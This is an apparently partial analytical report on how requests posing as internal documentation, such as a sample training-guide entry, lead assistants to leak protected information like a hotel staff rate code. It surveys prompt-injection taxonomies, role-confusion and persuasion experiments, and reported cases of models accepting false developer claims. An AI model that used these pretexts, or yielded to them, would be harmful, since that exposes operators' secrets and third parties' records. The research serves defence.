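# Requests posing as internal documentation that lead language models to disclose protected information

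## How an internal documentation request is used to obtain protected information

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Companies build assistants on these models to answer guests, customers and staff. The company or person who deploys an assistant is its operator. The operator normally writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the conversation and that users usually do not see. Protected information is anything an assistant can read but has instructions not to disclose to the person it is talking to.

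Someone without access to protected information can try to get it by claiming to be a colleague who is writing a training guide, a manual, an audit record or a similar document, and asking the assistant for an entry in which the information would naturally appear. This method, documentation framing, is a kind of pretext, which is an invented identity or purpose that makes a request look legitimate. It takes no technical skill, since the requester types ordinary prose into the same chat box as everyone else.

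### What a deployed assistant reads

When a guest types a question into a chat window, the application sends the model much more than that question. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on language models, write the input as a context C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message, and d is a set of data segments (retrieved documents, web pages, tool results, the output of other AI agents, and stored memory). A well-behaved model follows the instructions in s and u and treats d only as material to work on. Much of d changes between turns. For example, when an assistant looks up a booking, the tool returns a record that adds the guest's name and dates to the model's input.

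The application joins all this into one sequence of tokens, the word fragments that models work with. In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) write the model's task as p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁:ₙ), the probability of the next token given every token so far. If the system prompt holds a secret, those tokens include it, and the formula doesn't distinguish tokens the model may repeat from tokens it may only use. Special marker tokens separate the operator's text from the user's, and training teaches the model to give the operator's text priority. But the markers are also text, as Evertz and colleagues point out, and training doesn't guarantee that the model will follow this priority. An instruction to withhold the secret is also part of the text, and it only makes some replies less likely.

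A database with access permissions returns a row only to users authorized to see it. An assistant already has the row in its context, so the row stays protected only if the assistant's reply doesn't reveal it.

Evertz and colleagues measured how much a secrecy instruction achieves on its own. They connected two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, to Google Mail and Google Drive. A user asked for a summary of an email containing an attacker's instructions to fetch a secret key from a file and mail it back. Without a secrecy rule, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a study's own scoring rule) was 99% for both models, over 100 trials each. A system prompt that forbade sharing confidential data and secret keys reduced the rate to 34% for the smaller model and 21% for the larger. When the attacker also used a technique to get around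 the rule, such as writing the instructions in another language, the rates rose to 97% and 94%. These models date from 2024 and the attack came through an email, so the results don't predict how a current assistant would respond to a request for a training guide. They do show that a secrecy instruction can stop many attacks and still fail when an attacker works around it.

Developers also train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks whose instructions prevail when they conflict. OpenAI, for example, assigns an authority level to every instruction. In Damianakis and Psounis's summary of several vendors' documents, the model-maker's hard rules rank highest, followed by the operator's prompt, then the user's message, and finally web pages, uploaded files and tool outputs, which have no authority. Text from a lower channel should not override a higher one "no matter how authoritatively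 it is phrased". Under this ranking, a user who claims to be a manager still has only a user's authority.

### What operators keep back, and what a leak costs

OWASP, a non-profit foundation that ranks software security risks, released its third list for language-model applications on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The security vendor Akamai notes that the new list widens an earlier entry, system prompt leakage, to "hidden context exposure". *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, from the training company SecureFlag, lists the system prompt, the developer's instructions, retrieved policy text, and the descriptions of the tools a model can call as hidden context. Customer records belong mostly under a separate OWASP heading, sensitive information disclosure, but someone with a pretext can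 ask for them too if the assistant can read them.

| Protected information | Where it usually sits | What a leak allows |
|---|---|---|
| The system prompt itself | Standing instructions | Outsiders learn the rules for refusing and filtering, and can aim later attempts at them |
| Credentials and codes | System prompt, tool definitions, staff notes | Whoever holds the code can use it at once, with no more help from the assistant |
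| Internal policy and decision rules | System prompt, retrieved documents | People can pose as favoured customers or claim exceptions they do not qualify for |
| Customer and staff records | Tool results, files, email | Harm to a third person who is not in the conversation and may never hear of it |

Prompt extraction means getting a model to reveal its system prompt, word for word or in substance. Attackers often use it as a step toward another goal. SecureFlag describes a support chatbot whose system prompt names the customer tier that is sent to a premium service agent. An attacker who reads that line can impersonate a high-tier customer. In another SecureFlag case, the attacker learns only the names and parameters of the assistant's tools. The attacker then knows what to target, even though no password has leaked and no rule has visibly been broken.

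The harm depends on what is leaked. Leaking an instruction to be polite to guests does the operator no harm, while leaking a key to an outside service may do a great deal. SecureFlag grades exposures from informational to critical on this basis, and advises developers to assume that users can discover everything in the hidden context and to keep credentials out of it. This advice is sound for codes and keys but harder to apply to customer records, because an assistant that answers questions about bookings has to read the bookings. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man warns that an assistant linked to an organisation's email, files or ticketing system can reveal more than is appropriate.

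A partial leak can also help someone work out protected information. For example, knowing the first two digits of a four-digit code leaves only a hundred possibilities. *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks* (2026) counts full disclosure, partial system instructions, and fragments from which someone could reconstruct protected content as breaches of confidentiality.

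### The hotel's staff rate code

In an invented example, a hotel chain runs a guest assistant on its website. The system prompt contains check-in times, the rules on pets, a description of the booking tool and a staff rate code, which employees type into the booking form for a large discount. The chain put the code there so the assistant could help employees whose bookings fail, and added a line telling the assistant not to give the code to guests. The booking form accepts the code from anyone who enters it. The chat is open to the public, and the assistant cannot check who is typing.

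So the code's whole protection is the text of the assistant's replies. Now consider three ways of asking.

In a **plain request**, the requester asks what the staff rate code is. The system prompt names this code and forbids giving it out, so the conflict is obvious and the request is the easiest of the three to refuse.

In the staff claim, the requester asks the same question but says that they work at the front desk. This is an authority claim, an unverified statement that the requester has the right to ask or is backed by someone who does. The operator's rule still stands, but it covers guests, and the requester now claims not to be one. The hotel could have closed this gap in its wording with a rule against giving the code to anyone in the chat, but that rule would also have turned away the employees the code was there to help.

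**The training-guide request.** The requester says that they are preparing a guide for new front-desk staff and would like a sample entry on applying the staff rate. They don't ask for the staff rate code, but the model includes it among the steps for opening the booking form and checking an employee's name, and the entry looks more finished with the code filled in.

The assistant can respond to the training-guide request in several ways. It can decline. It can write the entry but leave the code blank, which would still serve a real trainer, who can get the code from a manager. It can make up a code, so that the reply looks like a leak but isn't one. The requester can find this out by trying the code in the booking form, and a researcher scoring replies needs the real code to compare it with. Or the assistant can include the real code, which is a full disclosure even if the rest of the page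 looks ordinary.

The requester can also spread the request over several messages. *Just Ask* (2026) catalogues strategies for extracting system prompts, including some that take several turns. In one, the requester starts from the public documentation, complains that it is incomplete, and then invites the model to fill the gaps. In another, the requester demands the entire prompt, is refused, and then asks for the main principles, followed by slightly more detail. In the hotel example, the requester would first ask for an innocent outline of the guide and, some turns later, for the section on rates.

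### Who is asking, why, and for what document

The training-guide request combines an identity (a colleague), a purpose (training new staff) and a document (the sample entry that the answer is supposed to go into). The identity bears on whether the requester may have the code, the purpose explains why a colleague would want it written down, and the document affects what a complete answer looks like.

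Each can appear without the others. A requester can ask for a sample entry without saying who they are. A requester can also claim a role and a purpose without asking for a document. *Just Ask* describes a strategy in which the requester poses as a developer who needs to see the configuration because the model's responses differ from the documentation. The requester mentions documentation only as part of the reason and asks for the configuration directly.

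The claimed job, the training purpose and the sample entry can each be included in the hotel request or left out, which gives eight versions of the request. A tester who compares only the plain request with the full pretext has tried two of the eight. If the full pretext works better, the tester can't tell which of the three parts caused the improvement.

### Where the request belongs among known attacks

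Security researchers would classify all three hotel requests as prompt injection, which is text that makes a model depart from its operator's or user's instructions. There are more than a dozen competing ways to sort such attacks. Damianakis and Psounis propose a taxonomy, PIAtlas, that sorts them only by how the attacker wrote the text, leaving out the attacker's goal and the route of delivery. As a simplification, they assume that a model makes six decisions before it acts on an instruction, and that each decision depends on one part of the text. An attacker can change any of those parts while keeping the same goal. This gives six classes, which are divided into 34 techniques and 131 sub-techniques.

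| Class | Part of the text the attacker changes | What it would look like at the hotel |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | Asking for a sample guide entry in place of the code |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Formatting a message to look like part of the system prompt |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is to a filter | Writing the question in a cipher or another language |
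| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claiming a front-desk job, or a training need |
| Scenario framing | The situation the model acts in | Setting the exchange inside a story |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Dictating the reply's opening words |

PIAtlas classes authority claims as social engineering and includes among them "insider identity", where someone claims to be an administrator, a developer or the provider. The false front-desk employee fits there. A separate entry, "requester impersonation", covers text that poses as the person who set the task, such as a planted email that pretends to come from the assistant's own user. The training purpose fits a third entry, "business purpose", which covers claimed operational needs such as compliance or record keeping. According to Damianakis and Psounis, all of these tactics work because models absorb a human susceptibility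 to social pressure from the text they learn from, and further training then rewards helpfulness.

The request to write a document is harder to classify. PIAtlas lists a "document guise" under social engineering, but the term refers to a request that is itself formatted as an authoritative document, such as a memo with a numbered procedure. Damianakis and Psounis put requests for a sample, and requests for a larger non-fiction work of which the target is only a part, under instruction manipulation. (If the larger work were a story, the request would fall under scenario framing.) The training-guide request therefore falls into two classes, and a test that reports results for social engineering alone could miss what the sample entry contributes.

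Attacks often combine instruction manipulation with social engineering. Damianakis and Psounis gathered 444,498 attack instructions from twenty public datasets and labelled 8,663 of them. The two techniques occur together in 1,360 of the 4,663 templates drawn from benchmarks, the second most frequent pairing. Social engineering of any kind appears in 29% of those templates and in 67% of a sample of 4,000 entries from LLMail-Inject, a contest in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and could adapt to its defences.

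These percentages are weak evidence about training guides, because the class also includes flattery, threats, deadlines and offers of money. The figures count attempts, most of which failed. Only about 2% of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and one other contest reached their objective. A language model did the labelling, though its labels agreed closely with those the first author assigned by hand to 300 records. Damianakis and Psounis call their six classes a heuristic approximation.

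A jailbreak differs from a prompt injection, although people often use the two terms interchangeably. Someone who jailbreaks a model works against its safety training to get content that its makers trained it to refuse to anyone. The staff rate code is not that kind of content. Front-desk employees presumably share it with each other every week, and it needs protecting only because this operator told the model to keep it from this audience. Training against dangerous material gives a model no particular reason to withhold a discount code. Damianakis and Psounis make the same distinction. They classify extracting a confidential system prompt as an injection that breaks only the application's rules, and they don't count an attack as an injection if there are no operator or user instructions to override.

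The hotel requests are also direct injections, because the attacker is the user and types the text. In an indirect injection, the text is in a page, an email or a file that the assistant reads while working for someone other than the attacker, as in the experiment with the planted email. An indirect attack typically harms the person using the assistant, whereas the hotel requests harm the operator or another customer whose record is disclosed.

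Much recent research concerns the indirect kind. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) limits its taxonomy to that kind and excludes a user's direct instructions, but one of its observations also applies to the hotel. It notes that an email asking for the details of a planned share offering may be a legitimate request or an injection, depending on whether a colleague or someone else sent it. Similarly, a real training manager at the hotel chain might type the training-guide request word for word into a staff-only tool, and the right reply would then include the code. A filter that checks only the wording of the request cannot distinguish that manager from the stranger on the website.

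## Why a model may accept the claim

Like that filter, the hotel's assistant can judge the request only by its words. Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model might answer a stranger as if a real training manager had asked. More than one may apply to the same leak. The explanations differ on which changes to a request or system prompt should make a leak more or less likely, and some have far better evidence than others.

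### A claim of identity is only more text

A staff website checks a user's identity by requiring something an outsider would struggle to supply, such as a password or a code sent to a registered phone. In the hotel's public chat, an outsider can claim to work at the front desk as easily as an employee can.

Some invented numbers show how little such a claim proves. Suppose that 1,000 people open the chat. Five are employees who need the staff rate code, 20 are outsiders who want it, and the rest have other questions. Among the people who want the code, the odds that a given person is an employee are 5 to 20, or 1 to 4. Now suppose that 80% of each group claim to be staff. The claimants are 4 employees and 16 outsiders, and the odds are still 1 to 4. Bayes' rule gives the general form:

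odds after the claim = odds before the claim × (share of staff who make it ÷ share of outsiders who make it)

Here the fraction in brackets is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, so the claim doesn't change the odds. If every employee can pass a login but only 1% of outsiders can, perhaps with a stolen password, the fraction for a successful login is 100. The odds that the person is an employee then become 25 to 1, a probability of about 96%.

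A claim that anyone can make can still be some evidence if outsiders are reluctant to lie. If 4 employees and only 20% of 20 outsiders claimed to be staff, half of the claims would be true. But outsiders who discover that the claim works have good reason to start making it, and it becomes weaker evidence as more of them do.

Whether to disclose also depends on the stakes. Let p be the probability that the requester is entitled to the information. Disclosure is worthwhile only if

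p × benefit > (1 − p) × loss

where the benefit comes from helping someone entitled and the loss from helping someone who isn't. At p = 20%, the benefit has to be more than four times the loss. For a discount code it is probably much smaller than the loss. Say that giving an employee the code saves a phone call worth $10, and that a leak costs the chain $500 in discounts. Then p has to exceed 500 ÷ 510, or about 98%, and even the login above falls short. And since a real trainer loses little if the guide entry leaves the code blank, the extra benefit of printing it is smaller still.

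A model can't reliably tell employees from outsiders by reading the message more carefully. That doesn't explain why it would accept the claim, because a model with no way to authenticate users could reject everyone who makes it. Recent models often do reject a claim made without supporting evidence. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, Abbas and Xu (2026) told five assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus, Mistral Medium 3.5 and Llama 3.2) that the user had belonged to the team that built them, and asked whether they could verify this from the conversation alone. All five declined to accept the claim.

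The researchers then asked each model to write ten questions that would tell an original developer from an ordinary user. Claude refused because it had nothing to check the answers against. ChatGPT wrote some questions but said that good answers would show knowledge, not identity, and concluded that it could not verify the claim. Qwen and Mistral wrote questions about training data, internal tools and team structure. Abbas and Xu gave answers they had prepared from public information about the models and general engineering knowledge, and Qwen and Mistral graded them and declared the user verified. Llama accepted the claimed identity during a longer conversation.

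The same model had set the test, marked it and announced the result, with no outside record. A test helps only if outsiders fail it more often than insiders do. An outsider who can prepare from published material may pass as often as a real developer, which brings the ratio of their pass rates back towards 1.

Accepting the claim did not lead the models to give access to protected information in this experiment. When the researchers asked Qwen and Mistral whether the new status changed what they would disclose or do, both answered that it did not. Llama claimed to see details of its own configuration, including a context of 512 tokens. Some of its description of its surroundings did not match the Windows computer it was running on, and Abbas and Xu treat the whole account as unsupported rather than as a leak. Llama still refused to disclose concrete items such as keys and internal addresses.

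This is a small staged study with one reported outcome per model. For Qwen and Mistral, the finding about access is based on the models' answers about their own rules, which may not match what they do when someone asks for a specific secret. The opening question also told each model that identity was in doubt, whereas someone who asks for a sample guide entry mentions a job in passing and never invites the assistant to check it. The uniform refusals therefore show that these models can recognize an unverifiable claim when someone points it out, but not how often they do so when the claim is only background to a writing task.

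### Helpfulness against secrecy

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes two general reasons why training a model to refuse can fail, one of which it calls competing objectives. Developers train a model to predict text, then to follow instructions, and also to refuse harmful requests. These aims usually agree, but an attacker can write a prompt that sets them against each other, so that refusing requires a reply that the rest of the training makes very unlikely.

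A clear example is an attack that tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The instruction looks harmless, and training discourages the model from refusing harmless instructions, so it writes the phrase. Refusals rarely follow enthusiastic openings in the training text, so the model tends to go on to answer the request.

Wei and colleagues tested this on 32 harmful requests that OpenAI and Anthropic had used to probe their own models for weaknesses, and labelled every reply by hand. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to 3% of the bare requests and to 22% of those with the cheerful opening. Replacing that opening with a simple greeting lowered the rate to 6%. A second attack listed rules that excluded the usual words of a refusal. It succeeded on 25% of the requests, and on none when the researchers reversed the rules to encourage apologies and warnings.

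The altered versions are the most useful part of the experiment because they change only the part of the attack that, according to the theory, makes it work. But the test used only 32 requests, so 22% is seven successes and 6% is two. Claude v1.3, the other main model in the test, answered none of the requests with the cheerful opening.

In the hotel case, the user's request for a finished guide entry conflicts with the operator's secrecy rule rather than with safety training. The model was trained to follow both kinds of instruction, so it could be easier to persuade here than in a conflict over drug synthesis, which it has been heavily trained to refuse. If this explanation is right, the model should leak the code more often when withholding it makes the reply look less complete, and less often when it has an obvious way to be useful without it, for example if the system prompt tells it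 to refer trainers to a manager.

Later papers have classified educational pretexts as examples of competing objectives. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) lists requests made "for educational purposes" or "for research", and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) includes harmful requests disguised as innocent educational questions. A request for staff training material fits the same category. But these classifications do not measure how much the stated purpose adds to a request's chance of success.

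### Formats that refusal training may not cover

Wei and colleagues' second reason is mismatched generalisation. A model learns to read and write from an enormous range of text, while its refusal training uses a much narrower set of examples. As a result, the model can answer some requests that it has never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues demonstrated this with Base64, a standard way of encoding data as strings of letters and digits. GPT-4 had learned enough Base64 to follow encoded instructions, and it answered 34% of the harmful requests when both the request and the reply were encoded. The rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, stayed at 3%, but only because it mostly failed to understand the requests. The researchers concluded that making models larger would not remove the problem, since refusal training has to cover each new ability.

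A model might have learned to refuse when someone asks for a code or tells it to repeat its instructions, but have seen few examples in which the right response to a request for a manual entry was to leave something out. If so, how well the model protects the same information should vary with the format of the request. Adding requests for documentation to the refusal training should also help, at least for the formats added.

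The comparison with Base64 has an obvious difficulty, because Base64 is an unusual way to talk to an assistant, whereas people often ask for guides, templates and procedures. A developer training a model to keep secrets could easily include such requests. The training data may still not pair them with secrets, though, and outsiders can't check because they don't have the data. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that with closed models they could offer only "indirect confirmation" of their hypotheses. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* still described the two mechanisms as a "prominent hypothesis" and the specific causes of failure as insufficiently understood.

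*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* proposes that a model may resist several techniques one at a time but comply when an attacker combines them, because the combination is less like anything in its refusal training. In the 2023 figures, Claude v1.3 answered 0% of the harmful requests under the cheerful opening, 16% under the ban on refusal words and 38% under Base64. With all three together it answered 66%, more than the sum of the separate rates. If pretexts work the same way, a tester who sees an assistant refuse a false job claim and, separately, a bare request for a sample entry cannot infer that it will refuse the two combined.

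### A claim that seems to satisfy the operator's rule

Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation both describe a model that fails to follow a rule, but a pretext may also work on a model that is trying to follow the operator's rule exactly.

If a requester orders the hotel's assistant to disregard its secrecy rule, the order conflicts with the operator's instructions, which take priority under the instruction hierarchy. But a requester who says they work at the front desk isn't contradicting the operator, because the rule covers only guests. The assistant has to decide whether this person is a guest, and the instruction hierarchy doesn't help with that factual question.

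The training-guide request also specifies who will read the document. If the guide is for new employees, as the requester claims, the code will go only to people who are meant to have it. A model could accept this claim and produce the code without treating this as a violation of the hotel's instructions.

Damianakis and Psounis used vendors' documents to compile a ranking of the channels through which text reaches a model. True and false statements in the same user message therefore have the same rank, and the ranking doesn't specify when a user's statement may satisfy a condition the operator has written. A developer could train a model to treat a user's identity as unknown unless the operator's text supplies it.

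Arguably, the gap exists only for an overly literal reader. The hotel put its assistant on a public website, so "guests" plainly meant anyone who visits the site. An employee asked to apply the rule would understand that, as would a model that reads instructions for their purpose. How much the gap matters therefore depends on how a particular model reads rules. A tester could measure this by sending the same pretext to two copies of the assistant, one with the exception in its system prompt and one with a flat prohibition. If the gap explains the leaks, the flat prohibition should stop most of them. If both copies disclose the code about equally often, the leaks have another cause.

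Some evidence fits the argument without testing it directly. *Control Illusion* (2025) reports experiments in which the system prompt and the user's message gave contradictory formatting instructions, such as different reply lengths. GPT-4o pointed out the contradiction in only 12% of cases. In those replies, it followed the system prompt 47.9% of the time, the user 0.7% of the time, and neither in the rest. The paper suggests that this pattern comes from OpenAI's training on the hierarchy. If so, the training works best when the model notices a conflict, and a pretext that appears consistent with the rule gives it less of a conflict to notice.

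A claim of permission also appears to influence models by itself. Hu (2026), in *Silence Is Endorsement*, found that adding an unsupported statement of authorization raised the average approval rate for unsafe actions from 53% to 73.5% across nine open-weight models acting as safety monitors.

### Deference learned from human writing

Models may absorb a susceptibility to social pressure from human writing. This could include deference to rank, since in much of that writing employees do what managers ask and readers trust experts. Developers add the division between system prompt and user later, near the end of training. A claimed job title might therefore affect a model's behaviour even though it gives the user no extra authority under that division.

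*Control Illusion* compares the two kinds of authority. The experimenters took 100 ordinary writing tasks, such as drafting a blog post, and added pairs of requirements that could not both be met. In one condition, they put one requirement in the system prompt and the other in the user's message, then counted how often the model followed the system prompt. Across six models, the rate ranged from 6.8% for Llama 3.1 8B to 47.0% for GPT-4o.

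For three of the models, the experimenters then put both conflicting requirements into a single user message and attributed them to sources of unequal standing. One version used a chief executive and an intern. Others used a *Nature* paper and a personal blog, or a large majority of experts and a minority. The table gives the share of replies that followed the requirement from the higher-ranking source.

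| Model | System prompt over user | Chief executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 10.1% | 34.2% | 38.1% | 47.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.3% | 26.6% | 27.6% | 53.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 42.7% | 56.2% | 57.6% | 61.5% |

Every social framing scored higher than the system prompt with the same model. *Control Illusion* presents this as preliminary evidence that social patterns from early training can influence a model more than roles developers add later.

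The comparison is less direct than it looks. The experimenters swapped the requirements, so that each came from the chief executive in some trials and from the intern in others. A model that ignored job titles and always met the requirement it found easier would therefore follow the chief executive half the time, which is more than the 34.2% reported. Showing deference would require comparing that figure with the rate at which the same model followed the intern, which the table does not give. The layout also changed between the tests. If a model favours the user's message, that preference will lower its score when the rival requirement is in the system prompt, but not when both requirements are in the user's message, regardless of who is supposed to have made them.

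The order of the statements also made a difference for one model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which followed the expert majority in 75.6% of replies with one order and 30.8% with the other. For the chief executive, the figures were 32.8% and 20.5%, and the lower figure is almost the same as the model's score for the system prompt.

None of the trials set a chief executive's demand in the user's message against a contrary rule in the system prompt, as an authority claim does at the hotel. The conflicts concerned formatting, where a wrong choice does no harm, and the models date from 2024. The results make it plausible that a title influences a model, but they don't establish that it can outweigh an instruction to keep a secret. Experiments that keep the request the same and change only the persuasion around it, including a set from the Wharton School, test that question more directly.

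If models defer to rank, a request from a supposed regional director should succeed more often than the same request from a supposed trainee, even though neither can prove their position and both would have an equal right to the staff rate. The other explanations don't predict this difference. Under the hierarchy gap, for example, the employee's claimed rank shouldn't matter.

### Who appears to be speaking

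The style of a message can also affect how a model treats it. Applications tag each part of the input with its role: system, user, tool output, the model's own reasoning, or its reply. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) investigated whether a model's internal record of where text came from follows those tags or what the text sounds like.

To measure the model's internal state, the researchers placed the same passages of ordinary web text inside each of the five kinds of tag. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the tag from the numbers the model computes for each token. Because the passages were identical under every tag, the probe could learn only the trace the tags left. For any new token, it gives a probability for each role.

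The researchers applied the probe to a short conversation about gardening. With correct tags, it gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. This figure was 83% with all the tags removed and 85% with the entire conversation wrapped in user tags. In the last case, the probe gave the same text only a 2% probability of being from a user. The way the text was written had more influence than its tags. The pattern held in a larger test on four open-weight models, where text written by real users but tagged as tool output still scored between 76% and 88% for being user text.

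Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests, imitating the style in which the target model reasons. Six models that had resisted almost all of the bare requests and standard jailbreaks now complied about 60% of the time on average. Absurd justifications worked almost as often as plausible ones (60% versus 63% of attempts). When the researchers kept the argument but removed the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

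Another experiment used plain declarations instead of style. The researchers took web pages that an AI agent had to summarize and hid in them a fixed command to send a private file to an outside server. They surrounded the command with 212 different templates, some of which declared that the text came from the user. The probe measured how strongly the model represented the command as user text. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time in the lowest-scoring group and 70% of the time in the highest-scoring group. Attacks with higher scores succeeded more often even among templates that declared the same role.

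This is the strongest evidence for any of the mechanisms, in that it links an internal measurement to the outcome. It applies less directly to the hotel example because the experiments concern the roles that tags mark, and front-desk employee is not one of them. The person asking for a guide entry is the user, so a model can identify the source of the message correctly and still be wrong about that person's job. In Damianakis and Psounis's terms, role confusion concerns where a text appears to come from, while a claimed job and a training purpose mainly give the model a reason to comply.

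The experiments with declarations show that a plain statement about where text comes from can shift a model's internal state in the same direction as a real tag. They don't establish whether a plain statement about a person's employment has a similar effect. That is harder to study in this way because there is no real "employee" tag from which to train a probe.

Role confusion applies more directly when a requester imitates the operator's writing, for instance by formatting a message like a section of internal configuration. Role confusion may also affect the operator's own text. Ye and colleagues found that the probe's score for system text fell steadily the further a token was from the beginning, and that inserting extra system tags did not restore it. They suggest this is one reason long system prompts lose priority. A hotel that puts its secrecy rule after several pages of check-in times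 and pet policies might weaken the rule before anyone sends a request, although the researchers did not test this on secrets. Their probes covered four models with between 20 and 120 billion parameters, and they leave larger models to future work.

### What a manual entry calls for

The document format may also lead the model to disclose the code, regardless of who the supposed author is. The model has seen many chats in training where someone asks directly for a secret and is refused, so a refusal is a likely continuation in that setting. Manuals rarely contain refusals, and a numbered step that tells staff to enter the rate code is usually followed by something specific.

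This reasoning resembles Wei and colleagues' explanation of the cheerful opening. Once the model has written a title and two ordinary steps, it has to continue from them, and a refusal in the third step would fit badly. On this view, the requester doesn't need to dictate an opening phrase, because the format supplies one.

Many manuals print asterisks in place of a password or refer the reader to a supervisor for it, and the model has presumably learned from these as well as from manuals that include secrets. Whether it supplies a secret or withholds it may depend on the kind of document. A training guide can leave a blank without looking unfinished, but a filled-in sample form looks wrong with an empty field, and an audit record fails its purpose if it omits the values under audit. If document type has an effect of its own, disclosure should be lowest for training guides, higher for sample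 forms, and highest for audit records when the claimed job and purpose stay the same.

Of the studies above, *Jailbroken* comes closest to testing this. One of its attacks asked for harmful material in the form of a Wikipedia article, with no claim about who was asking. GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 38% of the 32 requests, compared with 3% when the researchers asked plainly. When they also supplied a title for the article, the figure was 50%. Claude v1.3 refused every request, with or without a title. The document format therefore made a large difference to GPT-4 but none to Claude v1.3.

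However, an encyclopedia article is a public document, and the material was harmful content that the model knew from training, not a secret in its context. The researchers also counted any on-topic reply as a success without scoring its accuracy, but a staff code with one wrong digit would be useless to the requester.

The result also fits two explanations. Wei and colleagues treat requests for website content as a case of mismatched generalisation: the model can write such articles, but its refusal training had not covered them. It is just as possible that the model answered because an article is supposed to be informative and complete. To tell these apart, a tester would need two formats in which the model is equally unused to refusing, one that normally prints every value and one that normally leaves sensitive values blank. If the model reveals the code equally often in both, the gap in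 training is the better explanation. If it reveals the code more often in the complete format, the document type itself contributes to the disclosure.

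## Experiments that change only the wording of a request

To find out what a claimed job title adds to a request, an experimenter has to send two messages that differ only in the title, each many times, and compare the results. Otherwise a difference in length or politeness could explain the outcome. Several groups have run such experiments on social pressure, but they mostly asked for harmful content or planted their text in web pages and emails, and none asked an assistant for a sample entry in a training guide.

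### The Wharton experiments

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments, which come from the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania. The researchers tested seven principles of persuasion on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, had earlier described these principles in people. The researchers asked the model either to insult the user or to explain how to make a regulated drug, both of which it often refuses to do.

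For each principle, the researchers wrote a treatment prompt containing the persuasive cue and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context without it. In the authority pair, the user says someone has promised that the model will help. This person is a world-famous AI developer in the treatment prompt and a man who knows nothing about AI in the control prompt, and the rest of the message is identical. Two requests, seven principles and two versions made 28 combinations, and the researchers ran 1,000 conversations for each, 28,000 in all. A second language model judged whether each reply complied, and the researchers checked a sample by hand.

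Average compliance was 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the treatment prompts. Using the famous developer's name raised compliance from 32% to 72% for the insult request and from 5% to 95% for the drug request, although the model could not check whether he had promised anything.

In 70,000 conversations about three other insults and two other drugs, the average rise was smaller, at 28 percentage points instead of 39. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, the principles raised compliance in only half of the conversations. In the rest, the model complied or refused almost regardless of the wording.

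Meincke and colleagues now call the 2025 work preliminary. Its successor, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they reply. This time every request was for help making a regulated substance. The researchers grouped substances from official US lists by type, ran a pilot on every candidate, and drew six from those that the models helped with sometimes but not always. They ran 500 conversations for each combination of three models, six substances, seven principles and two versions, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

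Newer models often give partial answers, so the researchers replaced the yes-or-no score with three levels: no compliance for a refusal, partial compliance for a reply that gave some of the procedure but withheld details needed to carry it out, and full compliance for a reply that included those details. A language model assigned the scores, which correlated at about 0.73 with those of two human raters. The raters checked 70 conversations, according to Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, an article based partly on an interview with the researchers.

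Overall compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. It increased in all 21 pairings of a model with a principle, and 19 of those increases were statistically significant. Dolan describes these rates as compliance "in some capacity", which includes partial answers, so they don't measure how often a model gave a complete answer.

| Principle | What the 2026 treatment prompt changed | GPT-4o mini, insult | GPT-4o mini, drug | Three newer models, six substances |
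|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous scientist asks, not a stranger | 32% → 72% | 5% → 95% | 25% → 35% |
| Commitment | The user first asks an easier, related question | 19% → 100% | 1% → 100% | 47% → 83% |
| Liking | The user praises the model's explanations | 28% → 50% | 100% → 100% | 19% → 26% |
| Reciprocity | The user copied out notes for the model by hand instead of photographing them | 12% → 23% | 85% → 92% | 24% → 31% |
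| Scarcity | The request includes a countdown to a restart | 13% → 85% | 48% → 77% | 54% → 63% |
| Social proof | The user mentions that students often look for such methods | 90% → 96% | 1% → 18% | 57% → 76% |
| Unity | A sister asks, not a stranger | 2% → 47% | 30% → 54% | 23% → 45% |

Commitment accounts for a good part of the 2026 average; the mean rise across the other six principles is about 12 points. Commitment also has the least closely matched control, because the control is a single question while the treatment includes an earlier exchange in which the model answers an easier one. That earlier answer may make the model more inclined to be consistent, but it also gives the model a detailed reply to imitate. A requester who asks the hotel for an outline of the guide and then for the section on rates would be using the same sequence. *Just Ask* included the opposite sequence, in which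 the requester makes an excessive demand, is refused, and then asks for less. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the Wharton experiments did not include it.

### What the matched controls can and cannot tell an operator

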